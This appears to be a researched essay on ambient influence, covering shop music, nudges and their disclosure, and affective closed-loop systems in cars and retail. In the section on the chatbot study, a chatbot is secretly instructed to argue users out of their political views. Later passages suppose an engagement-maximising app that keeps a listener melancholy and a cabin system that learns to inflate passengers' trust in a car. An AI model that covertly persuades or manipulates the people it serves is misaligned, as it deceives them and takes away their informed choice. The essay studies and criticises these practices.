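People who say the music influenced them can also be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's theory implies that people will credit the music if it seems a plausible cause, even when it had no effect. Researchers can check for this by asking the same question of people who heard different music or none. If just as many of them report an influence, the answers are probably guesses.

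People may fail to notice a stimulus, an adjustment, an effect or a purpose, and researchers have studied some of these much more than others. Roschk and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that customers are often unaware of atmospheric stimuli that change their behaviour. Few studies have tested whether people notice an adjustment. The best-known evidence on whether people notice an effect comes from a study of a wine display, and some of the best evidence on whether they suspect a purpose comes from a study of a chatbot.

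### French music and German wine

For *The influence of in-store music on wine selections* (1999), North, Hargreaves and McKendrick put four French and four German wines side by side in a British supermarket. They matched the wines for price and dryness and marked them with national flags. For two weeks, they played French accordion music and German beer-cellar tunes at the display on alternate days. They swapped the positions of the wines halfway through, in case customers preferred one side of the shelf. The Decision Lab, a consultancy, adds in its summary, *How in-store music increased French wine sales by 330%*, that two researchers posing as shoppers noted what people bought.

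The Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds* gives the number of bottles sold:

| | French wine | German wine |
|---|---|---|
| Days with French music | 40 | 8 |
| Days with German music | 12 | 22 |

French wine made up 83% of sales with French music and 35% with German music. This difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, nearly four times the average effect of music on customers' intentions in the meta-analysis by Roschk and colleagues. However, that average compares music with silence. The sample was also small, at about six bottles a day, and everyone who came on the same day heard the same music.

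About half the buyers, 44 people, then answered questions. The researchers first asked why they had chosen their wine, and one person mentioned the music. They then asked what the buyers usually preferred and how far the music had made them think of France or Germany. Most agreed that it had. The researchers asked last whether the music had influenced the choice, and six of the 44 said yes (Browne, 1997, *Chardonnay Chauvinism*).

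These customers had heard the music and recognised what it evoked, but few believed it had affected them. The result is therefore not evidence for subliminal advertising, although the Los Angeles Times presented it that way.

The experiment cannot show which of the other 38 were mistaken, because it included no silent days. French wine's share of sales differed by 48 percentage points between the days with French music and the days with German music. If similar people came on both, at least 48% of buyers, or about 21 of the 44, would have bought the other country's wine had the other music been playing. That is far more than the six who said the music had influenced them. But some of those 21 could truthfully deny its influence. A customer who bought French wine while accordion music played might have bought it in silence too, and chosen differently only if German music had been playing.

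### When priming experiments fail to repeat

The calculation also assumes that the music affected which wine people bought. *In-store selection of wine* gives some reason to doubt this, because it repeated the experiment and did not find the effect. If music doesn't change which wine people buy, the 38 customers who said so were right. But the repeat may have had far fewer purchases to compare than its number of visitors suggests, since not every visitor to a wine store buys something.

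Damen, van Hest and Wernaart (2021), in *The effect of stereotypical music on the customer selection of wine*, moved the choice to a web shop and found a strong effect, which was considerably stronger among people who had to form a preference on the spot than among those who already had one. However, participants choosing between two countries' wines while stereotypical music plays can easily guess the purpose, so the experiment is weak evidence of unnoticed influence.

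North returned to the subject with Lorraine Sheridan and Charles Areni. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Background Music Influences Buying Behavior*, they found that background music had a surprisingly strong influence on what people buy and how much they will pay. This finding can't settle the doubts about the wine study unless independent researchers find the same.

A related finding has not replicated well. In 1982 Gerald Gorn reported that people tended to choose a pen in the colour they had seen advertised with music they liked. FORRT's *The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two later attempts to replicate this. One failed, and the other found a weak effect for products that people choose without much thought and none for more important ones.

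Psychologists call this kind of influence priming. A cue brings related ideas to mind, and these ideas shape what people do. Research on unconscious priming has been in doubt for more than a decade. In 1996 John Bargh and co-workers reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age. Stéphane Doyen and co-workers repeated the experiment in 2012 with infrared sensors and found no effect. When people timed the walks with stopwatches, the effect appeared only if the timers expected it. In 2018, 23 laboratories repeated a study in which people who thought about professors had scored higher on a quiz than people who thought about football hooligans. Across 4,493 participants, the difference was 0.14 percentage points.

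The wine study is more plausible than these. The music played while people were choosing, related directly to the choice, and only had to sway them between similar bottles. The observers knew which music was playing, but they were less likely to misidentify a bottle than to misjudge a walking speed. Still, an effect this large from 82 bottles probably overstates how much such music usually influences choices.

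### Reminding people where a mood came from

Music can also affect a choice by changing people's mood, and a classic experiment suggests that telling them about it could weaken the effect. In a study published in 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People were less satisfied on rainy days, but the difference largely disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather.

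Their explanation is that people use their current mood as information. Someone who feels gloomy when asked how her life is going takes the gloom as a sign that it is going badly. If she remembers that it is raining, she can attribute her mood to the weather and give it less weight. Similarly, a customer who feels content in a clothes shop may take this as a sign that she likes the coat, and a notice about the music could lead her to reconsider.

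In a second experiment, Schwarz and Clore had people describe a happy or a sad event in a small soundproof room. Sad memories lowered people's satisfaction with their lives, but much less if the researchers had said that the room tended to make people tense. Happy memories raised satisfaction whatever people believed about the room. Asking about the weather likewise changed answers on rainy days but hardly at all on sunny ones. Schwarz and Clore suggest that people look for explanations of bad moods and are less inclined to question good ones. If so, a notice in a shop would be less likely to work, because shops mostly try to put customers in a good mood.

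Later research has cast doubt on how much mood affects people's judgements of their lives. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) compared the weather with the answers of more than a million Americans and found no consistent link with life satisfaction. Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of mood on such judgements in nine experiments and found at most small effects. If mood barely affects a judgement, reminding people of the source of their mood will do little to correct it.

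These later studies concern satisfaction with life, and most people already have an opinion about that. Someone deciding whether she likes an unfamiliar coat may rely more on how she feels. Similarly, music in Damen and colleagues' web shop had more effect on people without a settled preference. Schwarz and Clore's theory is therefore worth testing in shops, but their results are too uncertain to show that a notice would protect anyone.

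### Nudges that come with a warning

Most direct tests of disclosure concern nudges, especially defaults, the options that take effect unless people choose something else. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that such methods "typically work best in the dark". In 2011 a House of Lords committee distinguished between telling people about a nudge directly and making sure a perceptive person could spot it. The committee thought direct disclosure was ethically better but accepted the weaker kind, partly because direct disclosure might make nudges less effective.

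Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested whether telling people about a default changes what they choose. They asked people to fill in an imaginary advance directive, which records the medical care someone wants if she becomes too ill to say. On some forms, the answers already ticked favoured comfort, and on others they favoured prolonging life. The researchers explained the ticked answers to some people before they started and to the rest only afterwards.

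Without a warning, 46.9% of people chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2% did when prolonging life was the default, a difference of about 17 percentage points. With a warning, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a difference of about 10 points. These are averages over five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. The default kept more than half of its effect when people were warned, although the effect was then statistically significant for only one of the five treatments taken separately.

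Some people learned about the default after answering, then answered again on a form with nothing ticked. The two groups still differed by 11 points. This complicates the proposal that designers ask people afterwards whether they approve of how a system influenced them, because the influence may already have shaped their preferences.

The choices were hypothetical, and the participants were mostly well educated. In a separate laboratory experiment, published in 2018, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues used a default to encourage people to contribute to cutting carbon emissions. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. None of these messages significantly changed the default's effect, though in an earlier version of the paper the researchers called the evidence on the first message somewhat inconclusive.

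*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications covering 15,855 participants. On average, nudges changed behaviour slightly more when researchers disclosed them, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Two corrections for publication bias reduced this difference to about zero, while another raised it to 0.40. In the studies that also included a group without any nudge, disclosed and hidden nudges worked about equally well. In the two field experiments, both about food, the average difference was 0.02. These results suggest that disclosure makes little difference to how well the nudges tested so far work.

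Other reviews have similar findings. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) finds fairly consistent evidence that nudges keep their effect when people have a good opportunity to detect and understand them, but also identifies six groups of problems with the research. According to a summary on a University of Pennsylvania website, disclosure helped in 38% of 87 tests and had no effect in 60%. Explaining how a nudge works was the only element of disclosure that seemed to make it more effective.

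Telling people about a nudge might strengthen it, because people may take a default as a recommendation, and an openly stated good purpose makes a recommendation more convincing. *Transparent by choice*, a study of online defaults, found that people complied more when whoever set the default volunteered its purpose. In *Nudging*, an experiment with 623 people, more participants also followed a default when the researchers disclosed it, although the effect depended on whether people decided quickly or slowly. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues add that some disclosures asked people to help the researchers, which probably inflated the average.

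A sign saying "We play slow music because it makes you spend more" gives a customer no advice. The experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues may be a better guide to this case, because they told everyone that other participants had received the opposite default, so nobody had reason to see the ticked answers as advice. The effect was smaller with a warning than without one. But about 88% of the results that Bruns, Fillon and colleagues pooled concern defaults, which, unlike music, work partly because people cannot be bothered to change them.

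### A chatbot that argues in secret

Some disclosures reveal who made something but not what it is meant to do. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Labelling the messages as written by an AI or a human expert did not change how persuasive they were, although most people believed the labels. An "AI-selected music" label might be just as ineffective, since it reveals neither the tempo nor the aim.

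Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden with open influence over a much longer time, using argument rather than surroundings. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

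The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a simple question about whether people supported a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

The two groups received very different amounts of argument, so the results don't show that openness made the arguments more persuasive. Four in ten people with the secretly instructed chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to encourage one. When the chatbot raised the subject, it typically used about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. For people who received a hidden argument, Velez and colleagues estimate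 an effect of 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a hidden argument might have come weeks before the final survey.

Participants in the open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on this than people who had chatted about autumn did. They still changed their minds, so knowing that someone wants to influence you is evidently not enough to prevent it, at least when the influence consists of reasons.

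Velez and colleagues also asked people in both long-term groups whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, a comparison the wine study lacked. People with the secretly instructed chatbot rated it only 0.13 standard deviations higher on this than people with the ordinary one, so few seem to have detected its purpose. They trusted the chatbot about as much as the other group did, but were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed harder would probably have more influence but lose more users.

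The chatbot had to wait for a suitable topic and raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations, whereas a shop's playlist reaches every customer for the whole visit. Hidden arguments leave a record in words, so Velez and colleagues think outside auditors could detect them. An auditor could measure the tempo of a shop's music just as easily, but would have trouble finding out that a car had slowed one driver's song on one evening unless the car kept a log.

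### Which ambient effects should survive disclosure

In 1994, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that people can correct for an unwanted influence on their judgement only if they know about it, want to correct it, know its direction and rough size, and are able to adjust. A customer who reads a shop notice saying that slow music tends to make people buy more still doesn't know how much more it will make her buy. She may put back something she would have wanted anyway, or put back nothing.

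Bodily effects are the hardest to correct, because people mostly can't control them. A driver who knows that a loud noise is coming may still jump. Roschk and colleagues report research in which blood pressure, breathing rate and skin conductance were higher with red than with blue. Knowing about this effect would probably not stop it. The city drivers whom Karageorghis and colleagues studied could hear that the songs were slow, and they still rated themselves as much calmer than with fast ones. Noticing the music did not cancel its effect on how they felt, and it may have raised the ratings, because people who believe that slow songs are calming may feel calmer for that reason, or say that they do.

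If belief helps, a car maker has little to gain from hiding the calming feature, and telling the driver about it might even make it work better.

Effects on judgement should be easier to weaken. A customer who realises that accordion music may be swaying her can compare the two bottles again, and one who knows that the music is meant to relax her can take another look at the price. But she has to remember this at the shelf, and by then she may have forgotten a sign by the entrance. If Schwarz and Clore are right about good moods, she may also see no reason to question hers. Walking pace probably falls somewhere between these cases. Customers can speed up when they think about it, but once they are looking for groceries they soon stop thinking about how fast they are walking.

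If an effect persists after people are told about it, a company could offer it openly and cannot argue that secrecy was necessary. But a notice does little to protect people who dislike the effect, so they need a way to switch it off. If the effect disappears once people know about it, disclosure does protect them, but a shop that depends on the effect has a strong reason to keep it secret.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether telling people about background music, light or scent changes its effect, as researchers have with defaults. A chain could play slow music in half of its shops and fast music in the other half, and put up a notice about the tempo in half of each group. But the trial would have to be very large, because even the Dutch trial of 140 beauty shops was too imprecise to detect a small effect of tempo. If the researchers had also split those shops by notice, the standard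 error for how much the notice changed the tempo effect would have been about twice that for the tempo effect itself. A laboratory study of breathing or pulse would be more practical. Researchers could tell some people beforehand that a song would slow down, and not tell others.

The timing of disclosure also needs testing. In the experiments on defaults, people usually read the disclosure shortly before they chose. A driver who gives standing consent might read one explanation in January and still be listening to slowed songs in June. The chatbot users knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, but weeks later, most of those who met it did not recognise it as persuasive.

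## Prototypes that sense a person's state and adjust the surroundings

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the music in advance and did not change it in response to each listener. The calming car would keep measuring its driver and adjusting her song. Engineers have built several systems that do all or part of this, and have tested some of them on people, usually a few dozen at most.

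### How the loop works and where it fails

Suppose the car aims for a pulse of 72 beats a minute. In this invented example, each trip round the loop has six steps:

1. A sensor on the driver's wrist takes a reading, *y*.
2. Software turns *y* into an estimate of her state, *s*, here a pulse of 80.
3. It subtracts *s* from the target, *T*. The gap is 72 − 80 = −8.
4. It picks the stimulus, *u*, whose predicted effect, *m*(*u*), comes closest to the gap. The best song available has a predicted effect of −4.
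5. After the song, it estimates her state again. Her pulse is now 79, so the measured effect, *e*, is −1.
6. It moves its prediction for that song part of the way towards the measured effect:

new *m*(*u*) = *m*(*u*) + *k* × (*e* − *m*(*u*))

If *k* is 0.2, the prediction changes from −4 to −3.4. After a few more disappointing plays, the software will pick another song.

The estimate in step 2 is often the weakest point. A fast pulse can mean anxiety or excitement, as Lin, Jing and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality*, a review of 82 papers on virtual and augmented reality systems that use body sensors. *A Minimalist Brain-Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* describes an attempt to control music with signals from two electrodes on the forehead, and reports that the data do not show successful emotion decoding.

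Better equipment helps somewhat. In 2019, Mariam Hassib and colleagues fitted 12 people in a driving simulator with brain and heart sensors. Software trained on each driver's own data classified valence correctly 78.9% of the time and arousal 68.7%. A car that misjudged arousal this often might play calming music to a driver who was already drowsy.

People who know about a sensor may also deliberately change what it measures. El Ali describes a prototype that let pairs of people see or feel each other's breathing, and some changed how they breathed to make a better impression.

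Delay is another problem. If a driver's body takes a minute or more to respond to a song, the traffic may have cleared by then. A system that acts on old readings can keep calming a driver who is already calm. *Music directs your mood* (van der Zwaag, 2012) describes a system for runners that predicts heart rate 30 seconds ahead and uses the prediction to choose the next song.

The measured effect in step 5 can also be wrong. The car plays its calming song when the driver's pulse is unusually high, and such a pulse tends to fall even without the song. Unless the software corrects for this, it will count that fall as an effect of the song and play the song more often.

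Finally, the University of Groningen (2012) describes a music player that can detect from a listener's body when a cheerful song has lost its effect through overplaying. Step 6 makes this possible, but a small *k* makes the prediction lag behind the change, and a large *k* lets a single odd reading distort it.

### A music player tested in an office

That player is one of the few closed-loop systems that researchers have tested over several weeks of ordinary work. Joris Janssen and co-workers developed it and first tried it on three people, using skin temperature to influence valence. In *Directing Physiology and Mood through Music*, van der Zwaag, Janssen and Westerink (2013) explain that a listener names a mood and the player picks songs that lead towards it.

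*The Affective Remixer*, by Chung and Vercoe, describes an earlier system that infers the listener's emotional state and then rearranges pieces of music to change it. The player skips this inference and directly targets a bodily measurement. In the larger test that van der Zwaag ran at Philips, this was skin conductance, which tends to rise with arousal.

Ten Philips employees spent about three weeks training the player. Each supplied 36 songs from their own collection and heard all of them in each of nine sessions, while doing their normal office work with electrodes on two fingers. For every play, van der Zwaag compared skin conductance in the last minute of the song with the last minute of the song before. She then corrected for the tendency of extreme readings to drift back toward the person's average. A reading one standard deviation above that average fell by about 0.39 standard deviations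 over the next song, averaged across all songs.

Even after nine plays, a song's effect was far from certain. The eight songs most likely to lower a person's skin conductance had an estimated 47% chance of clearly lowering it, a 38% chance of changing it little and a 15% chance of clearly raising it. At these odds, pressing a button marked "calm" would calm a driver less than half the time.

Eight of the ten people went on to the main test. Each completed 18 sessions, in which 16 minutes of neutral songs came before 32 minutes of songs chosen for their effect. In six sessions the chosen songs were likely to raise skin conductance, and in another six they were likely to lower it. In the other six, software chose each song based on the latest reading, to try to return the listener's skin conductance to the level measured during the neutral songs.

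Skin conductance was higher with the rousing songs than with the calming ones for almost the whole session, and people reported more energy after the rousing songs. The player could therefore influence people in the intended direction while they concentrated on something else. But no type of session changed average mood ratings by more than about 0.3 of a point on a seven-point scale. Skin conductance also rose in every type of session, and the calming songs only slowed the rise. Van der Zwaag attributes the rise to the drift that researchers often see as people spend longer on a task.

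Only the last six sessions were a closed loop, because the other playlists did not change with the readings. These six always opened with a rousing song. The software then picked calming songs 79% of the time, but skin conductance still rose. From the fifth song onwards, it was higher than in the sessions with only calming songs and not significantly different from the sessions with only rousing ones. The software detected the rise and responded to it, but the songs were too weak to bring the reading back down.

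The calming songs also left people in a less pleasant mood than the rousing ones. Van der Zwaag built each collection from happy, neutral and sad songs, so many of the calming ones were probably sad. A system that measures only arousal cannot detect that it is making someone sadder.

The employees attached the sensors themselves, so they knew about the sensing. Van der Zwaag told them only that she wanted to record bodily responses to music at work, so they did not know that the playlists were meant to change their state. The scheme of Frey and colleagues includes the same combination of open sensing and unnoticed influence, which they accept in their example of the pilot.

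People's ratings of their songs also only partly predicted how the songs affected them. Van der Zwaag sees this as an advantage of the player, because it can choose better than listeners who rely on their own judgement. It also means that whoever controls the player has information about the listener that the listener lacks.

### Music composed to order

A collection of 36 songs soon becomes familiar, but software can keep composing new music. *AI-Based Affective Music Generation Systems* (Dash and Agres, 2023) reviews 56 papers on software that composes emotional music. Some of these systems follow written rules, such as linking tempo to arousal, and others learn patterns from existing music. Systems that compose in real time can change a piece partway through as the listener's state changes.

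*AffectMachine-Pop* (2025) presents software that composes pop music from two settings, valence and arousal. The settings accounted for 93% of the variation in listeners' average valence ratings and 86% of the variation in their average arousal ratings, but averaging hides much of the disagreement between individual listeners. The ratings were also of the emotion the music expressed, and people can recognise a song as sad without feeling sad.

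The developers hope to connect the software to brain sensors, much as Zhang and colleagues do with their system. To choose music by its effect, they would need data on how people respond outside the laboratory. *The BEATS Dataset* (2026) describes a wearable device that records heart signals, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement while people listen to playlists. The playlists range in purpose from reducing stress to keeping people motivated at work, so whether the same reading counts as success might depend on the playlist.

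### Breathing, heartbeats and voices

Other prototypes give the body a signal to respond to. In 2015, Alexander Adams and co-workers proposed "mindless computing", technology that changes behaviour through automatic responses and so depends less on the user's motivation. In small pilot studies, they tested a plate that used coloured light to change how large a portion looked. They also tested a device that altered the pitch at which people heard their own voice, which leads speakers to adjust how they talk. People could see the light and hear the altered voice without realising how either affected them. But illusions of size usually persist even when people know about them, so the plate's purpose would not have to be secret.

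Jean Costa and co-workers used a more deceptive signal, a wristband that vibrated like a slow heartbeat. In their experiment with 67 people, published in 2016, anxiety stayed lower among people who received this false feedback than in the control group. In a second experiment, published in 2019, 72 people took maths tests under pressure. Slow vibrations reduced their anxiety and improved their scores, while fast vibrations did the opposite.

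The wearers felt the vibration, but it misled them about their own bodies. A person who feels calmer because her heart seems to be beating slowly is responding sensibly to what Barnhill would call a bad input. Telling her the truth would end the deception, but the vibration might then no longer calm her.

Asma Ghandeharioun and Rosalind Picard's 2017 system was designed to slow people's breathing while they worked at a computer. The screen brightens and dims, or a sound swells and fades, at the pace of slow breathing. Ghandeharioun and Picard found that people breathed more slowly and felt calmer. Users can notice the pulsing if they look for it, but they do not have to follow it deliberately. Such signals do not always work, though. The 15 pairs in El Ali's account did not start to breathe in time with each other.

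The best results in cars come from systems that ask for the driver's cooperation. Pablo Paredes and co-workers (2018) tested breathing exercises guided by seat vibrations or a recorded voice on 24 people in a driving simulator. Both methods slowed drivers' breathing without making their driving less safe, and breathing stayed slower after the guidance stopped. Nineteen of the 24 preferred the vibrations, which they found easier both to follow and to ignore.

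Stephanie Balters, Paredes and co-workers then tested the vibrations with 40 people driving a real car on a closed circuit. They reported in 2020 that drivers took up the guidance 82% of the time, and their breathing rate and physiological arousal fell. Every driver was willing to use the system again. The drivers in both experiments knew what the guidance was for and chose whether to follow it.

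Hassib and co-workers also tested coloured light in their simulator, after putting the 12 drivers in a bad mood. The drivers kept to their lane better with blue or green light than with none. They could see the light but may not have known its purpose. Each condition used a fixed colour, so the benefit did not depend on the sensors. A car maker could offer such a light without measuring anyone's emotions, but it would need a larger trial to show that the benefit is real.

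### Systems that maximise sales or listening time

The clothes shop's software works differently from any of these prototypes, because it has no target for anyone's body. For each tempo, *u*, it keeps an average, *V*(*u*), of the takings in the hours when that tempo was playing. It mostly plays the tempo with the highest average and occasionally tries another. If an hour brings in takings of *r*, the software updates the average:

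new *V*(*u*) = *V*(*u*) + *k* × (*r* − *V*(*u*))

This calculation is the same as the calming car's, except that it uses money instead of pulse. The formula doesn't include mood, but the software may still learn to relax customers if that raises sales.

With more data, such software can respond to moods it has no label for. Suppose a music app is designed to maximise listening time and records the hour and how often people skip songs. One listener rarely switches off late at night after a run of sad songs, so the app plays her more of them. The app now uses the combination of a late hour, sad songs and few skips much as it would use a label such as "melancholy", although no engineer wrote that label into the program.

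The University of Groningen's account of the music player includes a listener who feels melancholy, wants to stay that way and gets a suitable mix of songs. The app might play her exactly the same songs, but because its company chose a goal that happens to keep her melancholy, rather than because she chose to stay that way.

Another difference is that a loop with a bodily target stops acting on the person once it reaches the target, while a system that maximises listening time has no stopping point, because another minute of listening always counts as an improvement. An outsider can also inspect a target pulse of 72 and judge whether it is reasonable, but would have to measure people's moods to find out how the listening app affects them.

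### Why tailoring suits cars better than shops

A company may want to tailor music to individuals even if music has no effect on average. Take another invented example. Half of people spend 4% more with slow music than with none, and 4% less with fast music. The other half respond the opposite way. A shop that plays slow music to everyone gains nothing overall:

0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × (−4%) = 0

A system that gave each person the right tempo would gain the full 4%. The Dutch trial in 140 beauty shops found no clear effect of tempo on total sales, but a trial that plays one tempo to everyone in a shop cannot detect opposite responses like these. It therefore doesn't show whether real shoppers differ in this way.

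The average gain is smaller if the system sometimes chooses wrongly. If it identifies a person's type correctly with probability *p*, the average gain is 4% × (2*p* − 1), which is 1.6% if it is right 70% of the time and zero if it guesses at random.

A shop plays the same song to everybody, unlike headphones or a car with no passengers, where only one person hears the music. If 11 of 20 customers respond well to slow music and nine respond well to fast, playing slow music gains 4% from 11 people and loses 4% from nine, an average gain of only 0.4%. Averaged over all the ways 20 random customers might divide, the gain is about 0.7%, even if the shop knows exactly how each one responds.

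Shops would also learn more slowly than cars, which can take a new reading after every song and usually have the same driver. Suppose one customer's spending varies from visit to visit with a standard deviation of 30%. To detect the difference of eight percentage points in her spending between the two tempos with reasonable confidence, the software would need more than 100 visits at each tempo, or over four years of weekly shopping. It could learn faster by pooling data from similar customers, but the result would be less personal.

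Rodgers, Yeung and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Music Biometrics Influencing Customers’ Retail Buying Behavior*, describe a system in which a webcam would film shoppers' faces and software would compare their expressions to work out which music they enjoy. The experiment involved 386 customers of an optician in a Chinese city, who waited an hour on average for their glasses. But the music followed a timetable and did not respond to anyone's face. On the first day the shop played songs that customers had said they liked, followed on successive days by disliked songs, slow music, fast music and no music.

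In a survey at the exit, customers described the shop more favourably on the day with slow music than on the day with fast music. Music had no direct effect on how they felt about the wait. Each kind of music was played on only one day, so anything else unusual about either day could explain the difference. Rodgers and colleagues did not test whether the music changed what people bought, so the experiment is weak evidence that music sells glasses. It provides no evidence that facial analysis would help, because the results come from the survey rather than from readings of customers' faces.

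Customers knew they were filling in a survey, but the researchers deliberately did not tell them about the biometric equipment, reasoning that people respond differently when they know about such technology. If so, customers care whether a shop analyses their faces, and a shop that does not tell them may be taking away a choice they would have used.

Other researchers also say little about such data. *Reflective Computing* (Akhtar, 2026) examined 134 interactive systems from three decades of research and found that 56 of the papers did not address the data on inner states that their systems collected. In 51 designs, the system rather than the user set the pace of the interaction. Akhtar chose the systems as notable examples, so these figures do not describe the whole field.

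### Light, scent and trust in a self-driving car

Surroundings may also change what people believe about a machine. Chen and colleagues seated 24 people in a virtual reality simulation of a self-driving Tesla. Each person spent about 90 seconds in each of nine conditions, which combined blue, orange or no coloured light with mint, lavender or no scent. The light and scent did not affect how the car drove.

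Light and scent still affected how much people trusted the car to drive itself. Under orange light, they trusted it more with either scent than with none, but under blue light, scent made no difference. Without scent, they trusted it more under blue light than under orange. One passenger said blue lighting felt "technological and competent".

The evidence is weak for several reasons besides the small sample. The researchers measured trust with only two statements, and people's answers to them agreed poorly. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this agreement, was 0.38, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. It rose to 0.72 when they compared each person's answers with that person's own average, the comparison that matters most for this design. Both statements also referred to trust "in this cabin environment", which may have prompted people to link their trust to the cabin.

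People also noticed the influence. An experimenter held a jar about 4 cm from each person's nose four times per trial, and people then rated how much they liked the light and the scent. Lavender, which the researchers had chosen partly for its association with relaxation, raised arousal compared with no scent. Having a jar held under one's nose may not be relaxing, regardless of the scent, so a faint scent from the air vents could have quite different effects.

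If the finding holds up, it is more worrying than a change of mood. Chen and colleagues suggest that passengers who cannot judge an AI system's competence directly judge it by the cabin instead, and they recommend designing the atmosphere to build trust. But how far a passenger should trust a car depends on how safely it drives. If mint makes her trust an unreliable car that still lets her take over, she may be slower to intervene when it makes a mistake.

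The cabin in this experiment did not adapt to its passengers. A commercial system could try different lights and scents and keep whichever made passengers rate the car more highly or intervene less often. It would then learn to increase their trust even if the car drove no better.

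## Systems in use, and what people say they accept

At the end of 2026, drivers can buy cars that monitor them, and cars that combine light, scent, music and massage to create a mood. Carmakers mostly keep these two functions separate, or connect them only if the driver agrees. Systems that would read a driver's mood and act on it without being asked exist largely as patents, demonstrations and sales pitches.

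### Cameras that watch drivers

The European Union requires new cars to have systems that monitor the driver. The first set of rules, which includes drowsiness monitoring, initially covered only new models but has applied to every new vehicle since July 2024, according to Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. Distraction warnings became compulsory on all new cars and vans on 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

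Software can check for a tired driver's erratic steering, so a drowsiness warning does not need a camera, but the distraction warning uses one. Autotouring, a Luxembourg motoring magazine, describes an infrared camera that follows the driver's head and eyes. Service-Public, the French government's information site, says the camera is behind the steering wheel and mentions an audible alert at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. The EU's technical rules let a driver look away for about six seconds at those speeds and three and a half at higher ones.

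These warnings work only if drivers notice them, so they are close to the opposite of ambient influence. They also don't need to estimate a driver's emotions. But a camera that follows a driver's eyes can supply pictures of her face to other software. A brochure for the Swedish supplier Smart Eye's cabin-sensing system (Smart Eye, 2025) lists "mood and emotion" and a personalised cabin environment alongside drowsiness, seat belts and children left behind. Another brochure (Smart Eye, 2025) advertises the company's Affectiva software, which classifies emotions from facial expressions, for use in cars.

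MarkLines' *Smart Eye, Sweden secures two interior sensing design wins from Korean automaker* reports an order for interior sensing in two car models due to enter production in 2026. The buyer may want only the safety functions, so the order does not show that either car will estimate moods.

The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* reports that privacy advocates are wary of cabin cameras even if the systems work in real time and do not record. By requiring the camera, the EU rules have removed one practical obstacle to inferring drivers' moods, though the law determines whether carmakers may reuse the images for that purpose.

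### Cars that set a mood

Carmakers' documents describe several systems that change the cabin. Mercedes-Benz's *ENERGIZING COMFORT* advertises comfort programmes, Genesis sells a feature called Mood Curator, and Kia's *Useful functions*, part of an owner's manual, describes a light that responds to music. More ambitious systems are further from sale. 环球网's *跟“AI搭子”一起,解锁驾车新体验*, a Chinese news report from spring 2026, includes a Baidu executive's account of Dora, the company's AI agent for car cabins. GreyB's *What If Your Car Could Feel Your Mood?* summarises a General Motors patent, and Anderson describes Sony's patent application for billboard scents.

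| System | Status | What it senses | What it changes | Who starts the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz comfort programmes | On sale | Traffic, weather and trip length; bodily data if the driver links a Garmin watch | Light, massage, air conditioning | The driver |
| Genesis Mood Curator | On sale | No mood sensing mentioned | Music, scent, light, curtains, massage | The user, by choosing one of four modes |
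| Kia mood light | On sale | The music that is playing | Light | The driver, while parked |
| Baidu's Dora | Described by the company | Face, gaze, gestures, voice | Its own voice and the air temperature; it also suggests music and routes | The system, except for the suggestions |
| General Motors | Patent | Face, voice, heart rate, breathing, skin conductance, brain activity | Light, music, air, massage | The system |
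| Sony | Patent application | Billboards; passengers' age and gender | Scent | The system, under conditions that advertisers set |

Mercedes-Benz comes closest to the calming car with a "coach" that, according to one of its sites, recommends a programme to suit the driver's stress level and heart rate. The driver first has to connect her phone to the car and her watch to the phone, and consent to the data transfer. She then has to accept the coach's recommendation. A driver who has done all this and starts a programme called "Joy" knows that the car is changing her surroundings and why.

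Passengers may know less than the driver, because only the driver goes through the consent procedure. They still sit in the same light and air, though Mercedes notes that parts of a programme may differ for other occupants.

Mercedes sells the programmes by subscription, with a free first month. A driver who finds them useless can cancel, which gives the company a reason to please her. Under Sony's plan, the advertiser would be the paying customer. It would register a billboard on a server and could specify, for example, the time of day when cars should release the scent. The scent could also grow stronger as the car approached the billboard.

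The companies do not supply the evidence needed to support the effects they claim. Mercedes says its programmes can improve a driver's wellbeing and fitness to drive, but cites no trial. Genesis calls its Mood Curator "therapeutic". Any effect on driving could also depend on how long a programme runs, since Li and colleagues found that slow music left motorway drivers more tired than silence did in the last half-hour of their trips.

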